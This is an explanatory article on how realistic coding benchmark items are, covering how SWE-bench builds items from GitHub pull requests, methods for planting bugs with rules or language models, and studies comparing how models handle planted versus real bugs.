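# How realistic are coding benchmark items, and do they reflect real failures?

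## What is a coding benchmark item, and what would make it realistic?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well AI models write, repair or judge software. Each task, called an item, consists of some code, a request to the model and a method of scoring the answer. The benchmark's main score is usually the share of items that a model gets right. AI companies quote these scores when they release new models, and readers tend to treat them as a forecast of how the models will do at ordinary programming work. The accuracy of that forecast depends partly on how closely the items resemble such work. Many items are artificial because somebody deliberately broke working code to create them or clarified a request that was originally vaguer.

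### One item, taken apart

The usual example is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which drew its 2,294 items from the public history of twelve Python projects. Most later benchmarks of this type follow its method. One of its smallest items, `django__django-11099`, comes from Django, a framework for building websites.

The item's starting code is the whole Django repository (the project's files, with their history) as it stood just before the fix. Its request is a bug report, *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, in which Grosse told the Django developers that their rule for legal usernames accepted names ending in an invisible line break. The rule was a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, and it ended in `$`. Most programmers take `$` to mean the end of the text, but in Python it also matches just before a final line break. Grosse proposed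 ending the pattern with `\Z` instead, which matches only at the very end of the text.

The reference solution is the change that Django's developers accepted. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reprints this change, which replaces `$` with `\Z` in two lines of one file.

The oracle is whatever determines if an answer is correct. Here it is a set of automated tests, small programs that run the code and compare what it does with what it should do. In a later release, Django's *test_validators.py* lists usernames that the validator must accept, such as `jean-marc`, and usernames that it must reject, including one that ends with a line break.

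The model gets only the starting code and the request, not the reference solution or the tests (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). It returns a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add. A script applies the patch to a clean copy of the code and runs the tests. The patch doesn't have to look like the reference solution. For example, Grosse's own suggestion also replaced the `^` at the start of the pattern with `\A`, and a contributor confirmed on the ticket that the two behave alike in this setting, so a model that followed Grosse's suggestion exactly should pass too.

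The tests come in two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the starting code and pass once the reference solution is applied. They check whether the requested change was made, for example whether the username validator now rejects a trailing line break. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after, and are included to catch fixes that break something else. For example, Django's tests of minimum password length should still pass after a change to the username pattern. The median SWE-bench item has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

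A model resolves an item only if every test in both groups passes. Jimenez and colleagues name several kinds of failure, including "Breaking Resolved", for a patch that makes the requested change but breaks something that used to work, and "No-Op", for one that changes nothing the tests can detect, but all of them score zero. Other benchmarks score more finely. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), a set of 100 tasks written by practising engineers, awards partial credit against a weighted list of criteria, though some criteria must be met because a maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed them.

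### From a GitHub issue to an item

Most open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a website that also hosts discussion of that code. An issue is a post that reports a bug or asks for a feature. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers discuss and then merge or reject. SWE-bench builds its items from merged pull requests that resolve an issue, because these already contain nearly everything an item needs.

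Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from their twelve projects. They kept the 11,407 that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (a script looked for phrases such as "fixes #24") and that changed at least one test file. They then split each pull request by file path. Changes to files with a word like "test" in the path became the oracle, and all other changes became the reference solution. The request is the title and text of the issue, together with any comments made before the pull request's first commit, since later comments might have given away the answer.

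In the last stage, the researchers set up a working installation of each release of each project by hand. They ran the tests on the old code, added the reference solution and ran them again. They kept an item only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They also dropped an item if its tests stopped on the old code with an error about a missing name. This error often meant that the tests called a function that the reference solution had introduced, and nobody could guess its name from the issue. This left 2,294 items.

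OpenAI later paid software developers to check 1,699 items. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), three developers examined each item separately, and a serious objection from any of them was enough to remove it. The result was a 500-item subset called SWE-bench Verified. It was the standard version until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, citing faulty tests and models that had seen the solutions in training.

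The people who wrote the bug reports and tests did not have a benchmark in mind, which is both the appeal of this method and a weakness. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that issues and pull requests serve people who can ask each other questions. The description, the merged code and the tests therefore do not always form a self-contained task.

### Writing, repairing and reviewing

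Two of the main tasks in coding benchmarks are writing code and repairing it. In a writing task, the model produces new code from a description. HumanEval, an early and much-quoted benchmark, consists of short, self-contained problems that a few lines of code can solve. In a repair task, the model fixes faulty code. Most of SWE-bench is repair, although some of its issues ask for new features. Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025), in *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, distinguish resolving issues from the older field of automated program repair, where the repair program normally starts with a test that triggers the bug. A model working from an issue has no such test and must find the fault from a description.

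In a reviewing task, the model reads code and judges it: is there a fault here, and if so, where? The answer is an alarm or the absence of one, and the scoring has to allow for two kinds of mistake, the false alarm and the miss. Precision is the share of alarms that are right. Recall is the share of faults that the reviewer finds. Suppose a model looks through 100 functions, of which 10 are faulty, and raises 12 alarms, 6 of them correct. Its precision is 6/12, or 50%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. A model can buy recall by flagging everything and precision by flagging almost nothing, so researchers often combine the two in F1, their harmonic mean:

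F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55. F1 is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A model that flagged all 100 functions would have perfect recall and 10% precision, and an F1 of only 0.18.

Repair and review items need code with bugs, which can be real or planted. A real bug is one that a person or a model introduced by accident while writing software. A planted bug is one added to correct code on purpose by a person, a language model or a program that follows a rule. A mutant is a program with a small change planted by such a rule, such as "less than" turned into "less than or equal". The hole in Django's username rule was a real bug, but if someone recreated it today by changing `\Z` back to `$`, it would be a planted one.

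### Five respects in which an item can be realistic

Here is an invented function that smooths a series of numbers by averaging each run of neighbours:

```python
def moving_average(values, window):
    """Return the mean of each run of `window` values."""
    if window < 1:
        raise ValueError("window must be at least 1")
    averages = []
    for start in range(len(values) - window):
        run = values[start:start + window]
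        total = sum(run)
        averages.append(total / window)
    return averages
```

The sixth line should read `range(len(values) - window + 1)`. Without the `+ 1`, the loop stops one step early and the function leaves out the last average. Given the values 2, 4, 6, 8 and a window of two, it returns 3 and 5 when it should return 3, 5 and 7.

Suppose a benchmark builder made this item by deleting the `+ 1` from a correct version and wrote the request, "This function has an off-by-one error. Fix it so that the input 2, 4, 6, 8 with window 2 gives 3, 5, 7." Now suppose a programmer made the same mistake by accident in a sales-reporting program of several thousand files, and a customer writes, "The trend line on my dashboard stops too early. Might be since the update?"

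| Respect | Ten-line exercise | Customer's report |
|---|---|---|
| The fault | Planted | Arose by accident |
| The surrounding code | Ten lines | Thousands of files, nearly all irrelevant |
| The request | Gives the type of error and the right output | Gives a symptom and a guess |
| The scoring | One known input and output | The project's tests, and whether its maintainers would accept the change |
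| The frequency of faults | Certain: the request says there is one | Uncertain: some complaints turn out not to be bugs |

The two faults are identical, character for character, so a model that saw only those ten lines could not tell which one was planted. A planted fault can therefore be realistic if it is the kind of mistake that people or models really make. It is harder to tell whether a collection of planted bugs resembles a collection of real ones, and one plausible off-by-one error is not enough evidence.

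Surrounding code matters because much of the work in a large project is finding where to make the change, which the ten-line exercise doesn't require. The median SWE-bench item involves just under 1,900 files and about 400,000 lines, and its reference solution changes about 15 lines in a single function.

Requests vary more than the contrast above suggests. Grosse's report was real, yet it named the file, explained the cause and gave the fix. Brand and Denain consider suggested fixes normal in open-source bug reports, though they think screening items for clarity, as OpenAI did, leaves a somewhat biased sample in which the issue is always well written. Requests written by benchmark builders can instead become long lists of requirements full of function names. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) is one attempt to return to instructions that read like ordinary messages between colleagues.

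An item's scoring can be artificial even when everything else about it is real. Tests measure behaviour, and Reiter's *Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real-world utility?* notes that they usually don't check whether the code is clear, maintainable, secure and fast enough. Tests can also be stricter than the request. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) uses the term "specification-oracle gap" for tests that nobody can pass without information missing from the description, such as a constant's name or the exact wording of a message.

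Frequency, unlike the other properties, belongs to a set of items rather than to any single item. Every repair item contains a fault, but most of the code a reviewer reads at work is sound. As faults become rarer, a model's precision falls even if its skill stays the same.

Builders can mix these properties. One could delete the `+ 1` in the sales-reporting program and invent the customer's complaint, giving the item a planted fault, real surroundings and an imitated request. Another could take the programmer's accidental error out of its project and print it as the ten-line exercise, which would then contain a real bug but be artificial in nearly every other way. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, attributes SWE-bench's realism to its construction from merged pull requests. This is fair for the fault, the code and the origin of the request, but building items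 from merged pull requests does much less to guarantee realistic scoring and does nothing about frequency.

### Two senses of "real failure mode"

A failure mode is a recurring way in which either software or the model working on it goes wrong. Real software failure modes are faults that occur in real programs, such as off-by-one errors, text-matching patterns that wrongly accept a line break, and settings that the code ignores. Coding models also have failure modes in real use, such as fixing a symptom in one place and leaving its cause in another.

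One SWE-bench item shows both senses of "failure mode". Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, formatted a certain heading wrongly when a user had switched on a particular setting, which is a failure mode in the first sense. Jimenez and colleagues gave the item to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for the purpose. SWE-Llama edited the right function, but its version behaved as if the setting were always on, so it failed a test that ran with the setting off. This is a failure in the second sense, and nobody would have predicted it from a list of the bugs in Sphinx.

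A benchmark can be realistic in one sense and unrealistic in the other. A collection of real historical bugs may never provoke the mistakes that users of coding models complain about, and a wholly artificial exercise may provoke them reliably. The two senses overlap more as models write more of the world's code, because a model's mistake becomes a fault in real software once it is merged.

### Realism and difficulty

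An item's difficulty doesn't show whether it is realistic. The short exercises in older benchmarks were both easy and artificial, but plenty of real work is easy too. The Django fix, for example, replaced `$` with `\Z` twice. Brand and Denain report that the developers who screened SWE-bench Verified estimated that 39% of its items would take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes and another 52% under an hour. A competition puzzle can be too hard for most professionals and still resemble nothing they do at work.

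Selecting for difficulty can make a benchmark less realistic. Pigott chose the final 100 tasks of ExpertCrowd-SWE because they were hard for current models, which is sensible if the purpose is to distinguish between strong models. The median request is 148 words long, about the same as in SWE-bench, while the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Each task may be something an engineer would really have to do, but the set as a whole has a larger share of hard tasks than an engineer's usual work.

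Some items are hard only because they are defective. If the hidden tests require a function name that isn't in the request, most models and most people would fail. For this reason, the developers who screened SWE-bench for OpenAI judged whether each item's request and tests were fair, and separately estimated how long the work would take a developer if they were.

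## How are artificial coding items made, and why?

People plant bugs mainly because real ones are slow to collect. Jimenez and colleagues kept only about one in forty of the pull requests they gathered for SWE-bench, and Jiang and colleagues describe setting up working installations as the most labour-intensive part of building such a benchmark. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) compares the work of collecting real bugs with that of planting them in Flask, a framework for building websites. The 11 Flask items in SWE-bench took an estimated 38 hours of human work, or about three and a half hours each. Planting bugs in a single recent version of Flask required only one installation and produced 267 faulty versions in 47 minutes, most of it computing time, for $2.47 in model fees.

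Bugs from public projects may also be in a model's training data together with their fixes. Researchers call this contamination, and it was one of OpenAI's reasons for giving up SWE-bench Verified. Newly planted bugs avoid part of the problem, since a model is unlikely to have seen the faulty version or any discussion of it. However, the fix for a planted bug is usually the original code, which may have been public for years. A model that has memorised the file could restore it without working out what was wrong.

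A planted bug also comes with a known fix, because the builder knows which lines changed and can restore them. For a real bug, the builder has to rely on the developers' fix, which may include unrelated cleanup.

### Fixed rules

The oldest way to plant a bug is to apply a fixed rule, which researchers did long before language models could write code. A program parses a function into a syntax tree, a diagram of its parts, then picks a part at random and alters it. Yang and colleagues wrote 13 such rules for Python. One adds 1 to a number or subtracts 1, another swaps the two branches of an if/else, and several delete code, such as a loop or an assignment. Another rule drops a term from an expression, which could turn `len(values) - window + 1` into `len(values) - window`, the fault in the `moving_average` example.

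Many of these changes have no effect that the tests can detect. Swapping the branches of an if/else broke a test about half the time, but reordering the methods of a class broke one less than 2% of the time, because method order rarely matters in Python. The SWE-bench team (2026) later wrote 14 rules for JavaScript, and only 17% of the 35,697 changes generated with these rules passed validation.

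Rules cost almost nothing to run, but they produce a narrow range of mistakes. Many rules change a single token (one symbol or word of code) or remove a single block. Others, such as shuffling the lines of a function, produce errors that hardly any programmer would make. To get harder items, Yang and colleagues also merged several planted bugs into one. This makes the fix longer, but the combined bugs may be unrelated.

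### Asking a model for a bug

In the LLM-Modify method, the builder shows a language model a working function and asks the model to break it. Yang and colleagues told OpenAI's o3-mini to introduce a logical error that would make existing tests fail. Each time, they gave it three suggestions drawn at random from a list of nine, such as mishandling an empty input or shifting a loop boundary by one. They ruled out syntax errors, which are too easy to find. They also forbade comments about the bug, because the model otherwise tended to add one showing where it was.

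*Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues, 2026) reports similar giveaways in DebugBench, an earlier benchmark whose creators used GPT-4 to plant bugs. Some of the programs contain the comment "Here is the bug", and one has a variable called `unclosedString`. Python can't parse 832 of the 1,414 faulty Python programs. A model can find bugs like these without understanding what the program is supposed to do.

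Forbidding comments does not make the bugs more varied. When Yang and colleagues spot-checked their LLM-Modify bugs, the large majority were simple assignment mistakes, such as swapping the values assigned to two variables. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) tried a more elaborate version called BugInstruct, in which an agent (a model that can open and edit files and run commands) looks through a whole project for a place to plant a bug. Their instructions suggested faults in which one part of a program unexpectedly changes data that another part is using. Most of the resulting bugs involved either such shared data or stale records of a program's state, so the instructions probably determined much of the mix of bug types.

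### Letting errors arise by accident

In LLM-Rewrite, another SWE-smith method, the builder deletes the body of a function but leaves its signature (its name and inputs) and its docstring (a short built-in description). A model then tries to write a correct new body. If the new version fails a test that the old one passed, it becomes an item. In *SWE-Synth*, Pham, Phan and colleagues (2025) used the same method on functions and whole classes from seven projects. They generated 21,804 rewritten versions and kept the 9,459 that ran but failed at least one test.

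One of their examples comes from pydantic, a library that checks data. The class below converts data to and from base64, a way of writing any file as plain text. In simplified form, the original is:

```python
class Base64Encoder:
    def decode(cls, data):
        try:
            return base64.decodebytes(data)
        except ValueError as error:
            raise PydanticCustomError(...)

    def encode(cls, value):
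        return base64.encodebytes(value)
```

One of SWE-smith's fixed rules removes `try` blocks. It skips this class's `decode` method as too simple, but if it didn't, the method would have no error handling, and invalid data would cause a raw Python error instead of pydantic's own message.

When Pham and colleagues had a model rewrite the class, one version contained almost exactly this fault, because the model had left out the error handling. Another version used `b64encode` and `b64decode` in place of `encodebytes` and `decodebytes`. The two pairs do nearly the same job, but `encodebytes` adds line breaks to its output and `b64encode` doesn't, which caused a test to fail. None of SWE-smith's 13 rules replaces one library function with another, and a rule that did would have to make matching changes in both methods. The model changed both because it used one approach for the whole class.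 A programmer who didn't know that other code relied on the line breaks could easily make the same change.

Rewriting has two drawbacks. The signature and docstring may not mention a detail like the line breaks, so some of the bugs are failures to guess an undocumented requirement. The rewritten function can also differ from the original in many harmless ways. Restoring the original fixes the bug but also undoes all these other changes, which makes the known answer less useful. Pham and colleagues found that such reversals made poor training examples, so they used a model's successful repairs instead.

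### Adding a feature

Sonwane and colleagues devised a method called FeatAdd to produce accidental bugs on a larger scale. They told an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 to think of a new feature for a project and build it, making related changes in at least two files without breaking anything that already worked. If any of the project's tests then failed, they saved that version of the project as a bug. New features break old ones in real projects too, often in files that seem unrelated.

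The resulting changes add 416 lines and affect 4.2 files on average, compared with about 6 lines and 1.2 files for the changes in SWE-bench Verified. About half of the added lines are documentation, and about half of the files are new.

Some of the "bugs" are not faults. One FeatAdd item is based on a version of Faker, a library that generates invented names, addresses and other data, with a new category of technology data. An old test failed because the new category was not on its fixed list, so the item's bug report describes the category's presence as a bug. Another item comes from Pygments, which colours program code for display. A change had made one of its colour schemes easier to read, and a test failed with the message "congrats, you improved a contrast!" and a suggestion to update the stored values. In both cases, a developer would normally update the test. To pass the Faker item,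 a model has to remove or hide the new category.

FeatAdd relies on the agent making mistakes. Sonwane and colleagues acknowledge that it may stop working once models can add features without breaking anything, and LLM-Rewrite has the same weakness.

### Running real fixes backwards

A project's history preserves many real bugs in the code from just before each fix. Yang and colleagues tried to put these bugs back into current versions of projects. Applying a fix in reverse usually failed because later changes had moved or altered the lines around it, so they gave a model the fix and the current file and told it to undo the fix's effect. They tested this method, PR Mirror, on 100 Django items from SWE-bench. It recovered 92 of them, and 84 broke exactly the same tests as the originals. Bugs made this way are very close to real ones, but their number is limited by the number of fixes available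 to reverse.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, used reversed fixes to train a model that plants new bugs. They started from four collections with more than 134,000 issues and fixes, left out every project in SWE-bench Verified, and selected 13,407 fixes from 688 projects. For each fix, they gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, the complete corrected file and trained it to write the patch that would bring the bug back. The trained model can plant bugs in files it has never seen, and it chooses both where to edit and what to change.

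In a second version, SWE-at-Scale+, the trained model instead describes the bug in words, specifying where to edit, what to change and what effect to expect. Another model then makes the edit. Chen and colleagues presented it as an ordinary change, without mentioning bugs, so that the second model's existing associations with bugs would not influence the edit.

Training a bug generator on real fixes makes its bugs less repetitive. When Chen and colleagues generated 200 bugs for each of 50 files, 88% of the usable bugs from SWE-at-Scale, which is trained this way, were distinct, compared with 62% for LLM-Modify. SWE-at-Scale used about 17,000 tokens per item, while FeatAdd used 2.3 million. SWE-at-Scale's items are harder for current models than those in SWE-bench Verified, and engineers who compared its bugs with real ones tended to find the generated bugs at least as plausible.

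The training set still has biases. It contains only bugs that somebody noticed and fixed, and Chen and colleagues balanced the types of bug where they could, so the proportions differ from those in the projects. Many fixes also add something, such as a missing check, so a model trained on reversed fixes may learn mostly to remove code.

Szalontai and colleagues also learned from real mistakes, but took them from programming exercises. They searched a collection of almost 14 million solutions to coding problems and paired accepted solutions with rejected attempts by the same person at the same problem. They kept 10,310 pairs in which the two programs differed only slightly. At first they trained models to write out the whole faulty program, but the models often returned the correct one unchanged. Training a model to write only a diff worked better.

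They then used this model to corrupt 3,438 correct programs, with ten attempts for each. They removed duplicates, programs that Python couldn't parse, programs that still passed their tests, and programs less than 80% similar to the original. The remaining 12,629 programs make up a benchmark called MegaBugFix. Most are short programs with small slips. The median correct program has 11 lines, and the median bug changes 3 lines. The similarity filter excludes bugs that alter much of a program. About 60% of the items are based on the published solutions to older benchmarks, including HumanEval, so contamination remains a risk.

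### Keeping only what breaks a test

Whatever the method, the builder has to separate bugs from harmless changes. The usual way is to run the existing tests on each altered version and keep it only if at least one test that used to pass now fails. Those tests become the item's fail-to-pass tests. About half of SWE-smith's 100,074 candidates passed this filter. Yang and colleagues report the following results for their main methods:

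| Method | Attempts that broke a test | Median lines changed | Model cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 40% | 5 | None |
| LLM-Modify | 56% | 3 | 0.4 cents |
| LLM-Rewrite | 35% | 24 | 3.9 cents |
| PR Mirror | 34% | 14 | 5.5 cents |

LLM-Rewrite's figure is low partly because the model often wrote a correct function. But an attempt can also introduce a bug that breaks no test, because no test checks the affected behaviour. The builder then discards that bug, even though it may have been realistic. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for SWE-at-Scale.

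This filter selects an unusual type of bug. Developers normally run the tests before they merge a change, so they catch most faults that break an existing test. The bugs that reach users are more often ones the tests missed. For example, Django's tests didn't catch the username rule that accepted trailing line breaks. SWE-bench could use that bug only because the developers added a test for it with the fix.

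In the Flask comparison, the 11 real bugs from SWE-bench broke 15 of 207 tests (7%), while the 267 planted bugs broke 422 of 474 (89%). Part of the gap exists because there were far more planted bugs. Yang and colleagues attribute it to developers writing most tests alongside working code, and to well-run projects rarely merging anything that breaks those tests. They see the planted bugs' wider coverage as an advantage for training, because a model can practise on parts of a project where no recorded bug has occurred.

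For about 41% of their items, Pham and colleagues selected functions in proportion to the number of tests that run them, so a function with 40 tests was ten times as likely to be chosen as one with 4. They reasoned that heavily tested code is central to a program and that bugs there matter more. But accidental bugs in such code are also the most likely to be noticed.

### Having a model write the issue

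A repair item also needs a request, but a planted bug has no user report to supply one. SWE-Synth uses the output of the failed tests as its request, and MegaBugFix simply presents faulty programs to repair. The other projects have a model write an imitation GitHub issue.

Yang and colleagues gave this model the patch that planted the bug, the code of a failing test, the test output and a real issue to imitate. They told it to copy the real issue's style, including any padding, and to add code that reproduces the problem, but not to explain the cause or name the failing test. Chen and colleagues used nearly the same procedure, while Sonwane and colleagues relied on the output of the failed tests.

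In SWE-smith and SWE-at-Scale, the writer has therefore seen the answer before it describes the symptom, so it may reveal where the fault is or use the exact terms that the tests check. Yang and colleagues did not screen their issues for leaked solutions or missing information.

The writer also lacks a user's experience of the software. In one BugPilot issue, the writer complains about a command-line option while guessing at its purpose. In another, the writer reports that examples in pydantic's documentation fail, but the demonstration code has no obvious fault and the writer never identifies the error.

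These flaws may matter little in training. Yang and colleagues trained one small model on items with generated issues and another on items with the original human-written issues. The models resolved 7.7% and 7.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, respectively, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. But the content of the request did affect how models worked. A model trained on generated issues tried to reproduce the bug in 379 of 500 attempts, compared with 127 for a model trained on requests that included a failing test.

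### Training and evaluation

Most of these items are meant for training. Typically, a strong model attempts them, and a weaker model learns from the records of the strong model's successful attempts. SWE-smith, SWE-Synth and BugPilot all serve this purpose. MegaBugFix is a benchmark, and Chen and colleagues present SWE-at-Scale partly as a source of items for evaluation.

Evaluation items have to meet stricter standards than training items. A comment that reveals the bug wastes one training example, but in a benchmark it raises the score of every model that reads it. Yang and colleagues say their items are unsuitable for evaluation as they stand. The tests that the bug breaks are still in the project, so a model can run them and see what is wrong, whereas SWE-bench hides such tests. The team could delete those tests and screen the issues, but they think evaluating models on planted bugs would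 also require a thorough study of how closely those bugs resemble real ones.

Success in training is weak evidence that bugs are realistic, because models also learn from plainly artificial ones. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model on equal numbers of successful repairs from each method, it resolved 8.6% of SWE-bench Verified after training on rule-made bugs and 9.2% after training on reversed pull requests, with a margin of error of nearly two percentage points. Only LLM-Modify did clearly worse, at 5.7%. Some researchers still infer realism from success in training. Szalontai and colleagues, for example, conclude that the bugs in MegaBugFix are realistic because all four small models they trained on it improved on two other bug-fixing benchmarks.

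Other training comparisons show small differences. Sonwane and colleagues trained a partly trained model further on one type of bug at a time. It scored 51.9% on SWE-bench Verified with FeatAdd, 50.7% with bugs from human-written changes and 49.9% with BugInstruct, which was no better than its starting score. *SWE-Synth* reports nearly equal results for models trained on 1,000 successful repairs of planted bugs and models trained on 1,000 repairs of real ones. Training on real bugs gave slightly better results on one benchmark and slightly worse results on the other. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes a comparison in which models trained on SWE-smith's large collection did slightly worse than models trained on SWE-Gym, a much smaller set of real issues, and concludes that real data is inherently more effective. That may be true, but the two collections also differ in projects,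 issue text and difficulty, so the result can't be attributed to the bugs alone.

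## Are planted bugs easier for models than real ones?

If planted bugs are easier to find and fix than real ones, benchmarks built from them make models look better than they are. This is hard to check by comparing two collections of bugs, like those of SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, because they usually differ in more than where the bugs came from. A matched comparison avoids most of this problem. A researcher takes one piece of correct code, obtains one version with a real bug and another with a planted bug, and gives models the same task on both. Any difference in scores is then likely to come from the bugs themselves.

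### Two bugs in the same chip design

The best-controlled comparison so far uses hardware code. Engineers describe chips in languages such as Verilog, at the register-transfer level (RTL), where the code specifies what each stored value becomes at every tick of the chip's clock. The code is divided into modules, which are roughly like functions in ordinary software. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested how well language models review these modules. Each model received a written specification and a single module, and had to judge without running the module whether it met the specification.

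The main benchmark covers 114 designs, each with a correct module and a faulty one. In 97 of them, the faulty module came from Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of code-writing models that had tried to write the module from its specification and got it wrong, so these are real bugs. Engineers planted the other 17 by hand. For 42 of the designs with a real bug, Mahmud also had a mutant of the correct module, with a change such as "equal" turned into "not equal". Both the accidental failures and the mutants come from a repair benchmark that Zhu and Ranawat (2026) present in *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?*

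Twelve models reviewed the 42 designs, which gives 504 judgements on each kind of bug:

| | With real bugs | With mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty modules that models accepted | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Correct modules that models rejected | 22.0% | 20.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 86.2% | 88.8% |

Models missed real bugs about three times as often as mutants. As a check, both conditions used the same correct modules, and the rate at which models rejected them barely changed. Overall accuracy differed by only 2.6 percentage points between the conditions. By comparison, when Mahmud told GPT-4.1 to trace the logic and give its explanation before its verdict instead of after, its accuracy on the main benchmark rose from 69.7% to 86.0%.

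Mahmud suggests that mutants are easier because they change one visible symbol, whereas an accidental bug sits in code that a model wrote to look right. The type of mutant also seems to matter. Across the full set of 50 mutants, models missed an exchanged operator, such as "and" for "or", in only 1 of 300 cases. They missed a swap of the two outcomes of a choice in 6 of 120 cases (5.0%). That is close to the miss rate for real bugs, although six misses are too few to support a firm conclusion.

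### The paired test

Mahmud checked the difference with an exact McNemar test, which suits paired results. Each model gives two verdicts per design, one on the real bug and one on the mutant. Pairs in which the model caught both bugs or missed both don't help to decide which kind is easier, so the test leaves them out. That leaves *b* pairs in which the model missed only the real bug and *c* pairs in which it missed only the mutant. If both kinds were equally hard, each of these *n* = *b* + *c* pairs would be as likely to fall one way as the other, like a coin toss. When *c* is the smaller number, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

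p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, c)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k things from n. The totals of 28 and 9 fix the difference between *b* and *c* at 19. If *b* were 24 and *c* were 5, for example, p would be about 0.0005. Mahmud reports a value below 0.001.

### Six bugs that weren't bugs

The main benchmark originally had 120 designs. After running the models, Mahmud looked into suspicious test failures, such as modules whose output had differed from the correct version's only once or twice, and found six "faulty" modules whose logic was fine. One copies its input to its output. The simulator runs that kind of code only when an input changes, so the output had no value at the start, and the module failed 2 of 100 comparisons. All 12 models called it correct, and each of these right answers was at first counted as a missed bug. Three other modules contained an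 instruction that makes the simulator delay a signal, and the delay was too long for the test's clock.

These six modules accounted for 59 of the 118 missed bugs on the original 120 designs. The three modules with delays all came from one fine-tuned version of the code-writing model, and they made most reviewers appear to miss 30–50% of that version's bugs. Once Mahmud removed those three modules, nine of the twelve reviewers missed none of the version's bugs.

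Two of the six designs also had mutants, so they would have entered the matched comparison and could have added up to 24 false misses to the 28 genuine ones. Removing them therefore narrowed the gap between real bugs and mutants, which makes the result more credible.

### How far the hardware result goes

The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the McNemar test assumes that the pairs are independent, and these aren't. The 504 pairs come from only 42 designs, so one subtle bug can produce up to 12 misses, as happened with the copying module. Some of the models are also closely related. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, appears both with and without extended thinking.

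The gap remains even without Llama 3.3 70B, which accounted for 9 of the 28 missed real bugs and 4 of the 9 missed mutants. The other 11 models together missed 19 of 462 real bugs (4.1%) and 5 of 462 mutants (1.1%). Ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than mutants, though eight of them by only one or two.

The 42 real bugs are also a narrow sample, since all are errors by Qwen2.5-Coder models in small, self-contained modules. A human engineer's mistakes in a large chip might be easier or harder to spot. Memorization could also explain part of the gap. The correct modules come from a public benchmark, VerilogEval, which the reviewing models may have seen in training. A mutant is a nearly exact copy of such a module, so a model that remembered the original could notice the one altered symbol. Memorization would help less with Qwen's faulty attempts, which may look quite different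 from the original.

A model can also get a low miss rate by rejecting almost every module, correct or not. Across the 114 designs, the models rejected correct modules 325 times and missed only 59 bugs. GPT-4.1 missed under 2% of bugs, but it also rejected 59% of the correct modules. Mahmud also checked whether the models had flagged faulty modules for the right reason. They usually had, but Llama flagged 74% of the faulty modules and correctly explained the fault in only 41%. False alarms matter even more in ordinary work, where most code is correct, and replacing mutants with real bugs doesn't measure them any better.

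### Repairing the same kinds of bug

Zhu and Ranawat's results also show a gap in repair, though without matching the mutants to the accidental failures. Given a faulty module and its specification, GPT-5.5 repaired 78 of 79 mutants (98.7%) but only 81.5% of 260 accidental failures. The gap was wider without the specification. The model repaired 91% of the mutants, with the help of a diagnostic message from a checking tool, but only 57% of the accidental failures. This may be because a mutant leaves most of the module intact, so its purpose is still obvious from the code. An accidental failure may come from misreading the specification, in which case the code is a poor guide to what the module should do.

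However, the two groups contain different designs. The accidental failures come from tasks that a model had already got wrong, so those tasks were probably harder to begin with. Zhu and Ranawat also gave GPT-5.5 the specification without any faulty code, and it wrote a correct module 76.9% of the time, nearly as often as it succeeded when given the code. Many of its "repairs" may therefore have been written from scratch. If so, the score on accidental failures depends largely on how hard each module is to write, and much less on the bug.

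The scoring rule could affect results more than either the bug or the design. The figures above exclude the first clock cycle, when some stored values are still undefined. When Zhu and Ranawat included that cycle, GPT-5.5's score on the mutants when it was given the specification fell from 98.7% to 64.6%.

### A twelvefold gap in code review

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) found a much larger gap in ordinary software. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, they gave five models 100 small code changes with planted bugs and 50 real pull requests from projects such as React, Flask and Terraform. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 of 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real pull requests. The other four scored between 0.75 and 0.81 on the planted bugs and 0.05 or less on the real pull requests. Kumar and colleagues conclude that testing models only on planted bugs may overstate their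 ability by up to twelve times.

The planted and real changes also differ greatly in size. The median planted change was 5 lines long and the longest was 40, while the median real pull request was 117 lines. Kumar and colleagues consider size the strongest predictor of a model's score. But their data can't separate the effect of size from that of origin, because only two of the 50 real changes were shorter than 50 lines.

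The size of the change also affected the scoring. A model's comment counted as correct if it named the right file, a compatible type of problem and a location within five lines of the listed bug. Claude Opus 4.6 judged unclear cases. Almost any comment on a five-line change meets the location requirement, while a reviewer has to find the bug to meet it in a 117-line change spread over several files.

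The answers for the real pull requests are doubtful too. Kumar and colleagues knew where they had planted their own bugs, but they located the real ones automatically, by treating the code that each fix removed or changed as the location of a bug. A fix that touches five places could therefore be counted as five bugs, even though some of the changes may be tidying that the developer did along the way. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to have people check the answers.

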